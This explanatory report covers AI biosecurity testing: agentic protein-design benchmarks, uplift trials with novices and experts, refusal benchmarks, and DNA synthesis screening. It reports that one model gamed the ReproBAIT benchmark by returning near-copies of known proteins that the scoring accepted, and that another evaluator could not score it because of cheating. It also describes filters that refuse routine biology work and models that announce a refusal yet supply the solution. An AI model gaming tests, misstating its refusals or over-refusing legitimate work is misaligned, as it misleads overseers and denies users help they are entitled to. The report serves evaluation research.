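So it would produce a flawless project about once in 37 attempts. This estimate may be too low, since a design can be useful without being perfect. It may also be too high, because ABLE supplies the correct answers from earlier steps when a task needs them, while an agent working alone would carry its mistakes into later steps.

Eleven specialists tried three of the tasks. They averaged 0.55 on planning, compared with 0.88 for both leading models, and 0.70 on choosing the best designs, compared with about 0.9. They scored 0.86 on running the design software, level with Claude Sonnet 4 and ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Specialists who had used such tools before scored 0.94. The planning comparison somewhat favors the models, because the specialists had only an hour to write a plan.

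These models are now old. In pre-release testing, SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave the best performance yet on every ABLE task it attempted, though it refused the highest-level planning.

### Rebuilding a tool from its paper

Some scientists who build biological AI tools publish a paper but keep the code private, either to sell the tool or to keep it away from people who might misuse it. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tests how much protection that gives by having AI agents write and train a working substitute. Each agent had the training data, one graphics processor, 12 hours without internet access, and either the full paper or only its abstract. A score of 100% means the substitute did as well as the original on one chosen measure.

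The team used three tools:

- ProteinMPNN, which proposes a sequence of amino acids that should fold into a given shape
- a commercial tool, which the team does not name, that designs small molecules
- RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures and is the most complex of the three

SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average, matching or modestly beating every other model SecureBio had tested by then. The later paper added newer competitors and gave separate results for each tool. The table shows the average of three attempts with the full paper.

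| Agent | ProteinMPNN | Molecule tool | RFdiffusion3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 109.5% | 100.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% | 99.5% | 99.6% (copied structures) |
| Kimi K3 | 92.0% | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 76.7% | 99.9% | 18.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed on RFdiffusion3 but was scored as successful. It built a lookup table of known proteins and returned entries from it, so 86% to 98% of its "new" structures were nearly identical to existing ones. These passed because the main measure checks only whether a structure can fold as intended, which real proteins can. The team caught the problem by comparing the output with a public database. R&D World reports that METR could not produce a number for the same model in pre-release testing because of cheating.

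The mean of all Sol's results in the paper, including those from abstracts, is about 96% if the copied structures get credit and 62% if they score zero. SecureBio's earlier figure of 82% matches neither, so it probably comes from a different set of tools or attempts.

Scores above 100% also need careful interpretation. ProteinMPNN is scored on how often the amino acid it proposes matches the one in the natural protein. The original matches about 51% of the time, and Claude Opus 5's best version matches about 57%. The team attributes the higher score to heavier optimization for that measure and does not claim the substitute is a better tool overall.

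It is also unclear how much the agents worked out for themselves. ProteinMPNN and its code have been public since 2022, and an AI judge found signs that agents recalled details they had not been given in 17 of 24 attempts on that tool. It found such signs in only three of 24 attempts on the molecule tool, whose code has never been released. The second result is therefore more worrying for anyone relying on secrecy, although the task was easy enough that the abstract alone was sufficient and every agent scored about 100%.

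Each attempt cost $21 on average. But the agents received the training data, which someone trying to copy a restricted tool might not have. For tools dangerous enough to restrict, controlling access to the data may now offer more protection than withholding the code, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues call for more research on that option.

### From the computer to the laboratory

Most of these results exist only as files. The exception is a laboratory trial of the ABC-Bench robot task, in which Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model. A human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions, photographs of the robot's deck and the location of each ingredient. When the model's program produced an error, the assistant pasted the error message back, and the model usually fixed the problem on its next try. Sequencing confirmed that all three experiments produced the right DNA.

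The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulated test, probably because it did not always check its work with the simulator, whereas the assistant kept reporting errors back to it until the program ran. An automatic test can therefore underestimate what a model achieves when working with a moderately helpful person.

However, the team had chosen a standard technique and a commercial kit, and a person with access to an equipped laboratory had prepared everything. The result shows that a model's code can work on real equipment when the step is routine and a robot performs it. It is much weaker evidence about work that depends on skilled hands or on noticing that cells look unhealthy.

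The gap between the tests and real work is wider for protein design. ABLE omits laboratory testing to avoid creating a hazard, and it provides the software already installed, although setup can be difficult. ReproBAIT also scores designs by computer. In laboratory tests of the original ProteinMPNN, 76% to 88% of its designs folded correctly, which suggests that its computer score reflects how proteins physically fold. An agent's substitute for ProteinMPNN might do as well, but a matching score doesn't prove it. The molecule tool's score shows only that a molecule is chemically possible, not what it would do in a body.

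Mueller and Donoughe say it is an open question how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk. SecureBio likewise says that ABC-Bench does not show that AI has definitively made bioweapons easier to develop.

### What can distort an agent's score

An agent's score depends on both the model and its harness. In a separate three-hour trial on ProteinMPNN, Kimi K3 scored 71.9% with a simple harness and the full paper, but zero in Claude Code, the harness Anthropic makes for its own models, probably because Kimi K3's tool commands failed. The scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol changed by at most 1.6 points when the models moved from the simple harness to their developers' own.

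Some models score low because they stop before finishing the task. DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 0.29 on ABLE's task of running design software, but 0.97 excluding the runs it ended early, which implies that it finished about three runs in ten. The lower score reflects its performance unattended, while the higher one is closer to what a user could get by telling it to continue.

The time limit can also affect results. Running RFdiffusion3's original training code for 12 hours on the same hardware produced nothing usable, so the agents may have failed partly because they had too little time. In the same test, ProteinMPNN's original code reached 89% of the published performance, which makes the agents' results there more impressive. Judging by the computing bills, GPT-5.6 Sol used about three of its 12 hours on ProteinMPNN and Claude Opus 5 used more than seven, so some of Opus 5's lead could come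 from longer training.

Refusals distort rankings the most. In ABLE, seven of the 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, refused every task, which left the older Claude Sonnet 4 near the top. In ABC-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score for fragment design covers only the 42% of attempts it did not refuse. SecureBio therefore asks developers for helpful-only versions of their models and discloses which version, harness and tools it used.

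### Why safeguards need two scores

A refusal that spoils a capability test may be just what a developer wants in its public product. BioTIER measures those refusals directly. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt had to win approval in three rounds of review. *SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER** explains how the prompts fall into three groups:

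- 249 prompts seek the most dangerous information, which a model should refuse to give any ordinary user.
- 149 concern dual-use research, which a model should refuse to discuss with the general public but could discuss with vetted scientists.
- 144 are safe, and a model should answer them. Many deliberately touch on alarming subjects such as the history of bioweapons.

The first two groups make up the 398 high-risk prompts. A model could score perfectly on these by refusing everything, including biologists' legitimate questions, or on the safe prompts by answering everything, including dangerous requests. Both rates are therefore needed to judge whether a model can tell high-risk prompts from safe ones.

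GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI treats as High in biology, refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. That means it answered about 135 prompts that SecureBio thinks it should have refused, and refused only one or two that it should have answered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the high-risk prompts, the highest rate among the 52 models in the *BioTIER* paper, but answered only 76.3% of the safe ones.

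Suppose 10,000 people ask biology questions and ten of them want something dangerous. At these rates, Sol would answer three or four of the ten and turn away about 100 harmless users. Sonnet 4.6 would probably answer at most one of the ten and turn away almost 2,400 harmless users. In practice, Sonnet 4.6 would turn away fewer, because its mistaken refusals were concentrated on borderline questions, which most users don't ask. Which model is better depends on how much harm one dangerous answer could do, which neither rate measures.

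*RefusalBench* (2026), a separate test of 19 models, argues that ranking models by refusal rate alone gives the wrong order. It uses Youden's *J*, the share of dangerous requests refused plus the share of safe requests answered, minus one. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 0. On BioTIER's prompts, Sol would score 0.65 and Sonnet 4.6 about 0.73. *J* is a fairer summary than either rate alone, but it treats a dangerous answer and a needless refusal as equally bad.

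Some of Sol's 34% shortfall may be deliberate, since OpenAI could reasonably decide to discuss some dual-use research with the public that SecureBio would reserve for vetted scientists. But several of Anthropic's Claude models refuse more than 90% of high-risk prompts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro shows that a developer can tighten safeguards with little effect on answers to safe prompts. Between May and July 2026, its refusals of high-risk prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to safe prompts changed by no more than about two points. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, and Grok 4.20's fell from 80.2% to 68.0%. Because companies can change filters without renaming the model, safeguard scores should be reported with the date of the test.

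No open-weight model in the study refused even half of the high-risk prompts, and the most permissive one answered 379 of the 398.

BioTIER uses single questions, but needless refusals appear to be much more common when agents do longer work. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and harness on 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 invented tasks that hid a danger in an attached file or dataset. Most combinations refused the routine tasks more often than the dangerous ones, with refusal rates ranging from 7% to 74% for routine tasks and from 1% to 62% for dangerous ones.

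Filters caused most of these refusals. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react to alarming words rather than to the biology. That seems right, although the test's design favors this result, because the routine tasks often contained such words and the writers kept obvious ones out of the dangerous tasks. The test therefore shows how the filters fail against concealment, but it can't measure how often they stop people who ask openly.

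### Refusals that still help

Testers often find replies that are hard to classify as either refusals or answers. When SecureBio ran ABLE on a GPT-5.5 checkpoint, the model often said it couldn't help and then offered a safer alternative, which sometimes contained a solution to the original task. On the planning task, every run included a refusal, but the model went on to research substitute plans that met many of the scoring criteria. On another task, it refused but kept using its tools and sometimes completed it.

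Take ten invented attempts. The model complies in four and succeeds each time. In the other six it says that it refuses, but three of those replies still contain a full solution. The evaluator could report any of these:

- a 60% refusal rate, counting statements of refusal
- a 40% success rate, giving every stated refusal a zero
- a 70% success rate, scoring whatever the reply contains
- a 100% success rate, leaving out the stated refusals

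The 70% figure is the one that matters for safety, because a malicious user can ignore the apology and use the rest of the response. The 60% figure makes the safeguard look twice as effective as it is, because the safeguard withheld the solution in only three attempts. The 100% figure is the refusal-corrected score, which does not measure protection.

SecureBio's own tests can classify the same partial answer differently. ABC-Bench counts a partial answer as a refusal if the model cites safety concerns. BioTIER counts it as an answer if it contains the substance of what the user requested, even if it includes warnings. Three AI models judge each BioTIER reply by that rule, and the majority decides. ABC-Bench's rule keeps attempts limited by safety concerns from lowering a measure of ability, while BioTIER's is better for judging a safeguard.

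One weakness of BioTIER's rule is that it gives accurate and badly mistaken answers the same mark. A model that answers a third of the dangerous prompts with nonsense is less of a threat than one that answers a tenth of them correctly. SecureBio plans to grade the quality of the answers as well.

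## Experiments that measure how much AI helps people in biology

Benchmarks and agentic tests measure what a model can do alone, but an attacker would be a person using a model, who might misread good advice, trust bad advice or never ask the right question. Uplift studies give people a task, let only some of them use AI, and compare the results. Two of the largest came out in February 2026, with results that seem to conflict. Novices with AI did far better than those without it on biology problems at a computer, but in a laboratory they were no more likely to finish the main task.

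### How an uplift study works

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a good example of the design, the laboratory trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

Researchers first decide whose abilities they want to measure. Active Site wanted to know what untrained attackers could do, so it recruited 153 adults around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields, so they were not necessarily new to science.

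An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and 76 to a control group. If participants had chosen their own group, the most motivated or skilled might have chosen AI, and their better results would have looked like a benefit of AI. With random assignment, such differences between the groups arise only by chance, which statistical analysis can account for.

The control group could use the ordinary internet, including YouTube, scientific papers and online textbooks. Active Site blocked AI tools on its laptops and network, which took some effort because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. It also blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask a friend for help. Four people in the control group later said they had occasionally used AI to help them study, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

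For safety, participants in such studies do harmless tasks that require the same skills as dangerous ones. In this trial they had to learn accurate pipetting, keep human cells alive, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure how much RNA a sample contained. The materials for each task were unrelated, so completing all five produced nothing dangerous. Participants got a goal and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions beyond safety training.

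Researchers should also choose the main outcome before they see any results, since otherwise they could pick whichever comparison looks best. Active Site registered in advance that its main outcome would be completing all three of the cell, DNA and virus tasks. Two coordinators collected both groups' samples into one set, so the staff who graded them did not know who had used AI. The participants did know, which could have affected how hard they tried.

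Studies report uplift in several ways, which are easy to confuse. If 10 of 100 people succeed without AI and 15 of 100 succeed with it, then:

- the gain is 5 percentage points
- the risk ratio is 1.5, because 15% is one and a half times 10%
- the odds ratio is about 1.6, because the odds rise from 10 against 90 to 15 against 85

An odds ratio is always further from 1 than the risk ratio for the same data, and the gap widens as success becomes more common.

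### The first studies

Early uplift studies tested planning, which is cheaper and safer to study than laboratory work. In RAND's 2024 study, small teams planned a hypothetical biological attack, some using only the internet and others using the internet and one of two AI models. Experts who graded the plans found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The models had their normal refusals, so the results may understate the models' knowledge.

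OpenAI published a study of GPT-4 in the same month, with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. It gave the experts a research version of the model that refused less. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. The larger gain among experts fits the idea that people need some knowledge to get the most from a model, but a study this size could easily produce that difference by chance.

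Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center, tested whether AI helps beginners with hands-on lab work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. Chemical analysis confirmed the protein in samples from three people with AI and two without.

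If AI had made no difference, chance would still have produced a first-attempt gap at least that large in its favor about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the AI's effect harder to isolate. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a pilot and learned more from watching people work than from the comparison. Volunteers using an earlier version of ChatGPT with vision and voice repeatedly got instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. This stopped with o1, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

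### What happened in the large laboratory trial

Active Site's participants could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally filter dangerous biology. All participants had a four-hour lesson in using AI before they learned which group they were in.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The table gives the result for each task. Most of the percentages are calculated from the differences and ratios reported in the paper.

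| Task | With AI | Without AI | Risk ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 |
| Keeping cells alive | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though the difference in keeping cells alive comes close. People with AI also succeeded at that task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended almost every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without it, and this difference is significant by the usual standard. That result deserves some caution because leaving out people who dropped out can undo some of the balance that random assignment created, and because the team tested several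 outcomes without adjusting for the extra chances of a fluke.

AI seems to have helped people get started. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached the step. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the count as 16 of 17. Both counts make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the steps come in sequence and one early lead can be counted several times. A separate statistical analysis put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

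The result surprised specialists. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues cite forecasts that 12% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% would with it. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat after seeing the results.

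### What the numbers allow and exclude

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so different outcomes for one or two people could have reversed the direction of the result. If one more person had succeeded with AI and one fewer without it, the risk ratio would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79. Active Site had planned for much higher success rates, 19% without AI and 40% with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

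The study could still rule out a very large benefit from AI. The 95% interval for the difference on the core tasks runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. That excludes both the 15-point gain in the forecasts and the 22-point gain in the team's own plans.

After seeing these results, the team combined all five tasks in one statistical model that also allowed for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range if the model's assumptions hold.

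For a task that 20 of 100 novices would complete without AI, the number who would complete it with AI is:

- 15 at the bottom of the interval
- 28 at the central estimate
- 52 at the top

The interval is therefore consistent with AI slightly hindering people, making no difference, or more than doubling the number of successes, but it makes a fivefold gain very unlikely. The same model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all, which includes gains too small to matter.

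The ratio also cannot apply equally to every task. More than half of the control group kept their cells alive, so even if everyone with AI had succeeded, the ratio for that task would have been only about 1.8. The team chose this analysis after the main one proved uninformative, which makes it weaker evidence than a preregistered result.

More participants would narrow the interval, because random error shrinks with the square root of their number. The limits of 0.74 and 2.62 are each a factor of about 1.9 from the middle of the range, which is 1.39 on a ratio scale. Four times as many people would halve the error on that scale and reduce the factor to its square root, about 1.37:

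1.39 ÷ 1.37 ≈ 1.01 and 1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.90

If the central estimate had stayed the same, a trial with about 600 people might thus have given an interval of 1.01 to 1.90, which just excludes no effect. In practice the interval would be wider, because the 1.42 is a prediction for a task that nobody in the trial attempted. Some of the uncertainty comes from differences between tasks, and only testing more tasks would reduce that part.

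Choosing tasks of the right difficulty might help more than recruiting hundreds of people. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody can finish without AI, since a high success rate in the control group leaves no room for improvement. But Active Site's core tasks were so hard that almost nobody finished them even with AI. A useful task is hard for the control group but achievable for people who get good help, and finding one takes slow, expensive pilot studies.

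### Why AI did not help more in the laboratory

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that text cannot teach. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, possibly because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

Another explanation is that the advice was wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Beginners have little basis for spotting such errors. People with AI first requested DNA-assembly materials sooner than the control group, but they were no quicker to request the right ones.

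In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right materials for assembling DNA, but only 12 of them succeeded. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* found that clumsy lab work explained fewer of these failures than it had seemed to. Many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those in the laboratory, and others had chosen an unsuitable method. Only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked.

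This raises the apparent success rate of the hands-on part from 12 in 56 (21%) to 12 in 29 (41%). The higher figure is an upper estimate, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. The recount covers only the AI group. In the control group, 14 people succeeded, but without a similar recount for them, it is unclear whether the models caused errors or merely failed to correct them.

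Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. This is reasonable, but better answers to old questions do not show that novices would understand the answers, act on them and do the laboratory work well enough.

SecureBio staff have also questioned how much a lack of laboratory experience protects against misuse. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial's results partly support this argument. People usually learn from a mentor how to keep cells alive, but 42 of the 76 people in the control group taught themselves in eight weeks. But most people in both groups failed the more complicated tasks, even with the equipment and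 materials supplied.

### Larger gains at the computer

The other February study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had 57 participants from outside biology. It used eight sets of tasks, including the SecureBio benchmarks described earlier, and gave participants up to 13 hours for the longest. They could consult several models, among them o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers.

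Its headline is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. This is still a large effect, and novices with AI did better than the control group on seven of the eight sets:

| Test | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
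| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology (VCT) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | – | 25.3% | 32.5% |

The exception was a set of long virology tasks, where the control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. The researchers had given everyone the published paper that contained the key method, which left less for a model to add. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. The result suggests that some of AI's value on other tasks comes from finding the right information.

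The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49%, nearly twice as much as the novices with AI. Participants seem to have second-guessed good answers or written poor prompts. They were also overconfident. Participants with AI were right about 45% of the time when they said they were completely certain, compared with about 35% for the control group.

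About 90% of participants with AI access gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. The paper concludes that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. This conclusion is too strong, because many of the questions concerned standard laboratory methods that a model could reasonably discuss, and participants who did not mention a problem may never have triggered a safeguard.

The study's design was less like a randomized trial than Active Site's. Ten people without a science background answered the shorter questions, alternating between using AI and working without it in a fixed order. Another 47 people, who could program, did the longer tasks in either the AI group or the group without AI. Alternating allows a fair comparison of each person's results with and without AI, but ten people are a small sample for drawing conclusions about novices in general.

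### Why the two studies disagree

The laboratory result of 1.42 is a risk ratio and the computer result of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so they cannot be compared directly. It is a coincidence that the first result's interval ends at 2.62 and the second's starts at 2.63. Expressed as ratios of success rates, the results are about 1.4 in the laboratory and about 3.5 at the computer. This gap is smaller than the one between 1.42 and 4.16, but it is still large.

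Much of the gap between results on computer tests and in the laboratory probably comes from what participants have to do with an answer. A novice can get full marks on a computer test by copying a correct answer into a box, but in the laboratory they have to carry it out, notice when something looks wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful help. An expert has already selected the relevant details for a test question, whereas someone whose cells are dying may not know which details matter. In Active Site's AI group, 40% of participants never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

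The control groups differed as well. SecureBio's virology test leaves out questions that novices could solve by web search, so novices without AI were bound to score poorly, which makes the ratio larger than it would be on an ordinary mix of problems. Active Site did not select its tasks this way, and its control group had good videos to learn from.

Both results can therefore be right. Models from 2025 gave novices much better answers to difficult written questions, but did not make them much more successful in the laboratory. A risk assessment that relied only on the computer study would overstate how far a beginner could get. The laboratory result probably understates what a patient beginner could do with more practice using AI or with a better model.

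### People with more experience

Experts could be a more serious concern than novices because they need less help and can recognize a bad answer, but they also have less to gain from AI on routine work. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the task, and researchers have much less evidence about experts than about novices.

Anthropic has run its own trials with biologists who have PhDs. In one from 2025, people using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task as people using only the internet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes two further trials, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic scenarios. In the testing for that card, with 33 biologists, scores averaged 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it, a statistically significant gain of about 70%. Graders judged none of the plans fully workable because even the best had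 flaws.

These gains are larger than the one Active Site estimated for novices, but Anthropic's participants wrote plans rather than doing lab work. A gain in written scores could shrink in the lab, as it did for novices. Anthropic also designed and ran the trials and reported on its own model. It concluded that the risk from known weapons was "very low but not negligible" given its safeguards, so it does not treat a clear gain in planning as proof that an attack would succeed.

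For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also used the graders' time estimates described earlier. These are cheaper than recruiting a control group, but graders can misjudge how fast a capable team would work.

There appear to be no randomized laboratory trials with trained biologists. METR explains that expert teams are harder to recruit than students, success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure, and the work needs closer oversight. The tasks would also have to challenge an expert while remaining harmless, and few tasks do both. A sensible first step would be to repeat Active Site's trial with biology graduates, who could do the basic work and might ask better questions. This would show whether the novices in the original trial failed to benefit because they lacked training.

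### What the developers contributed

AI companies contributed different combinations of money, models and advice to these studies. The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation paid the $1.9 million cost of Active Site's trial. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication. Hong and colleagues report that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. They also thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with design and operations. The three companies whose models the trial used presumably also helped switch off the classifiers.

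Industry money does not seem to have made the trial less rigorous, since the team registered its plans and published its code. But a finding of little uplift suits the companies that funded it. Because there were few successes, it is especially important that readers see the whole interval and not only the words "no significant difference".

Los Alamos paid for its own pilot, while OpenAI provided model access and technical help. The computer-based study came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers. The paper's main text lists no funder. Its first author, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, moved from Scale AI to OpenAI in June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

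### Results that age before they appear

The last session of Active Site's trial was on August 22, 2025, and the paper came out almost six months later. Four new frontier models appeared during the trial. Participants received GPT-5 for only the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days, so the trial provides little evidence about either. By December 2026 the leading models were several generations newer and scored higher on SecureBio's virology test.

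A developer may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but Active Site's trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run. METR therefore proposes large trials about twice a year, with quick benchmarks for each model in between. A trial could include several models at once, since adding one costs little once the participants are in place. Money is a smaller obstacle than finding people who can run such a study well. METR estimates that the trial cost less than the LAB-Bench benchmark ($2.9 million) but more than the Virology Capabilities Test ($0.4 million).

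Trials could also improve the benchmarks. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest finding the points where AI helps or misleads people in a large trial, then turning those points into tests for every new model. SecureBio and RAND did something similar when they compared the advice in Active Site's transcripts with the advice of newer models. With such a test, a developer could see signs that an old result no longer holds, months before another laboratory trial could confirm it.

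The twice-yearly schedule works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards when a later trial finds more uplift than expected. A developer can do this for a model on its own computers, provided it has built the stronger safeguards in advance. Nobody can recall copies of a model whose weights anyone can download, so the trial would have to come before such a model is released.

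## Tools that detect and block biological threats

A person who gets good advice from a model still needs materials, and almost every way to engineer a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, which companies make to order. Staff at Sentinel Bio, the nonprofit that helped fund Active Site's trial, worked with research partners to compare DNA orders with more than 200 other points where defenders could intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. They explain in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), their guide for the think tank IFP, that an order shows both what the customer wants and who the customer is.

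DNA synthesis screening also has the best-measured performance of the defensive tools. Metagenomic sequencing is already used for early warning, but the time it would save in a real outbreak has only been estimated. Most of the biodefense work that AI developers announced in 2026 is still planned, including their part in a new British laboratory.

### From an order to a decision

A customer sends the company a sequence, which is the order of the chemical letters in the DNA they want. Screening software compares it with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. Good software also compares the protein that the DNA encodes, because different DNA sequences can produce the same protein.

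An order can match a sequence of concern and still be harmless, because harmful organisms share many genes with harmless relatives. The Common Mechanism, a free screening tool now called Commec, therefore works in stages (Wheeler et al., 2024, *Developing a common global baseline for nucleic acid synthesis screening*). It looks for sequences of concern, then finds the organism that best fits the order and checks whether that organism is a regulated pathogen. It also identifies benign genes, so a company can clear an order that matched only because of one of them.

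The company's staff also check the customer's publications and institutional affiliations, and compare names with sanctions lists. When the software flags an order, a specialist reviews it and may ask what the DNA is for. The company then ships the order, refuses it or reports the customer to law enforcement. Many flagged orders are legitimate, because people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests often need pieces of dangerous viruses.

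Checking customers costs much more than checking sequences. Free software can screen thousands of DNA letters per second, but human review costs about $14 per customer. The IFP guide cites a study in which AI assistance cut this to $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210. If a company repeated the check for every order, human review would add between 7% and 20% to the price, while AI-assisted review would add less than 2%. Profit margins are thin, so the saving could lead smaller companies to start checking.

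Companies also have to decide which sequences count as dangerous, and no government has published a detailed enough list. If a company flags too many sequences, it loses legitimate customers. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a voluntary group that includes DNA makers and scientists, has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk and hopes regulators will adopt the result.

### Commec and SecureDNA

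Commec and SecureDNA are the two free screening tools still actively maintained. Commec belongs to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Swiss nonprofit, and started as a project of the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Companies run Commec on their own computers, so customers' orders stay private. People who evaluate AI models often choose it because anyone can inspect its code and databases.

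SecureDNA relies on a central database instead. The company's software encrypts each order before the comparison, so SecureDNA can't read the order and the company doesn't receive the list of hazards. Most tools search for overall similarity, which produces false alarms that an expert must review. *Random adversarial threshold search enables automated DNA screening* describes SecureDNA's method, which searches for exact matches to short stretches of hazardous genes. Its developers add predicted variants that would still work and discard any stretch that also occurs in a known harmless sequence. A match to one of the remaining stretches is strong evidence of a hazard, so software can screen most orders without expert review.

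SecureDNA can update its database for everyone at once, but companies have to trust a system they can't fully inspect. Commec's users can inspect everything, but IBBIS can't make them install updates. A public list of what to flag can also be an information hazard.

IBBIS released the second version of Commec in July 2026. IBBIS says the tool checks a short sequence in under a second, wrongly flags fewer than 2% of harmless engineered sequences, and catches more than 97% of dangerous proteins that AI has redesigned. Those figures come from an appeal for donations, so they need independent confirmation.

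According to the appeal, Commec needs between $206,000 and $420,500 for another year of development and will otherwise go into maintenance mode in November 2026. The lower amount is about 1% of what the OpenAI Foundation gave SecureBio for detection. IBBIS has never received money specifically for the tool, although leaders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft AI and Meta signed a public letter in favor of mandatory screening. A screening law would give DNA companies a reason to help pay for Commec, but the law would work better if a free tool were already well maintained when it took effect.

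### How well companies screen

The US standards agency NIST has run a monthly test with IBBIS, SecureDNA and the nonprofit MITRE since August 2025. DNA companies receive 1,000 sequences and mark each "flag" or "no flag". Only 400 count toward the score: 200 that a company should flag and 200 that it should not. NIST receives the results without the companies' names.

By July 2026, the median company caught 96.75% of the hazards and labeled 97.88% of the graded sequences correctly, according to NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. A company with both scores would miss six or seven of the 200 hazards and wrongly flag about two of the 200 harmless sequences.

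The passing score is stricter about missed hazards than about false alarms. A company has to catch more than 95% of the hazards but needs only a little over 75% accuracy overall. A company that caught every hazard could wrongly flag almost half of the harmless sequences and still pass. That priority makes sense for safety, but false alarms can create a lot of work. If a company received 10,000 orders and one was dangerous, even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean reviewing about 100 harmless orders to find the dangerous one.

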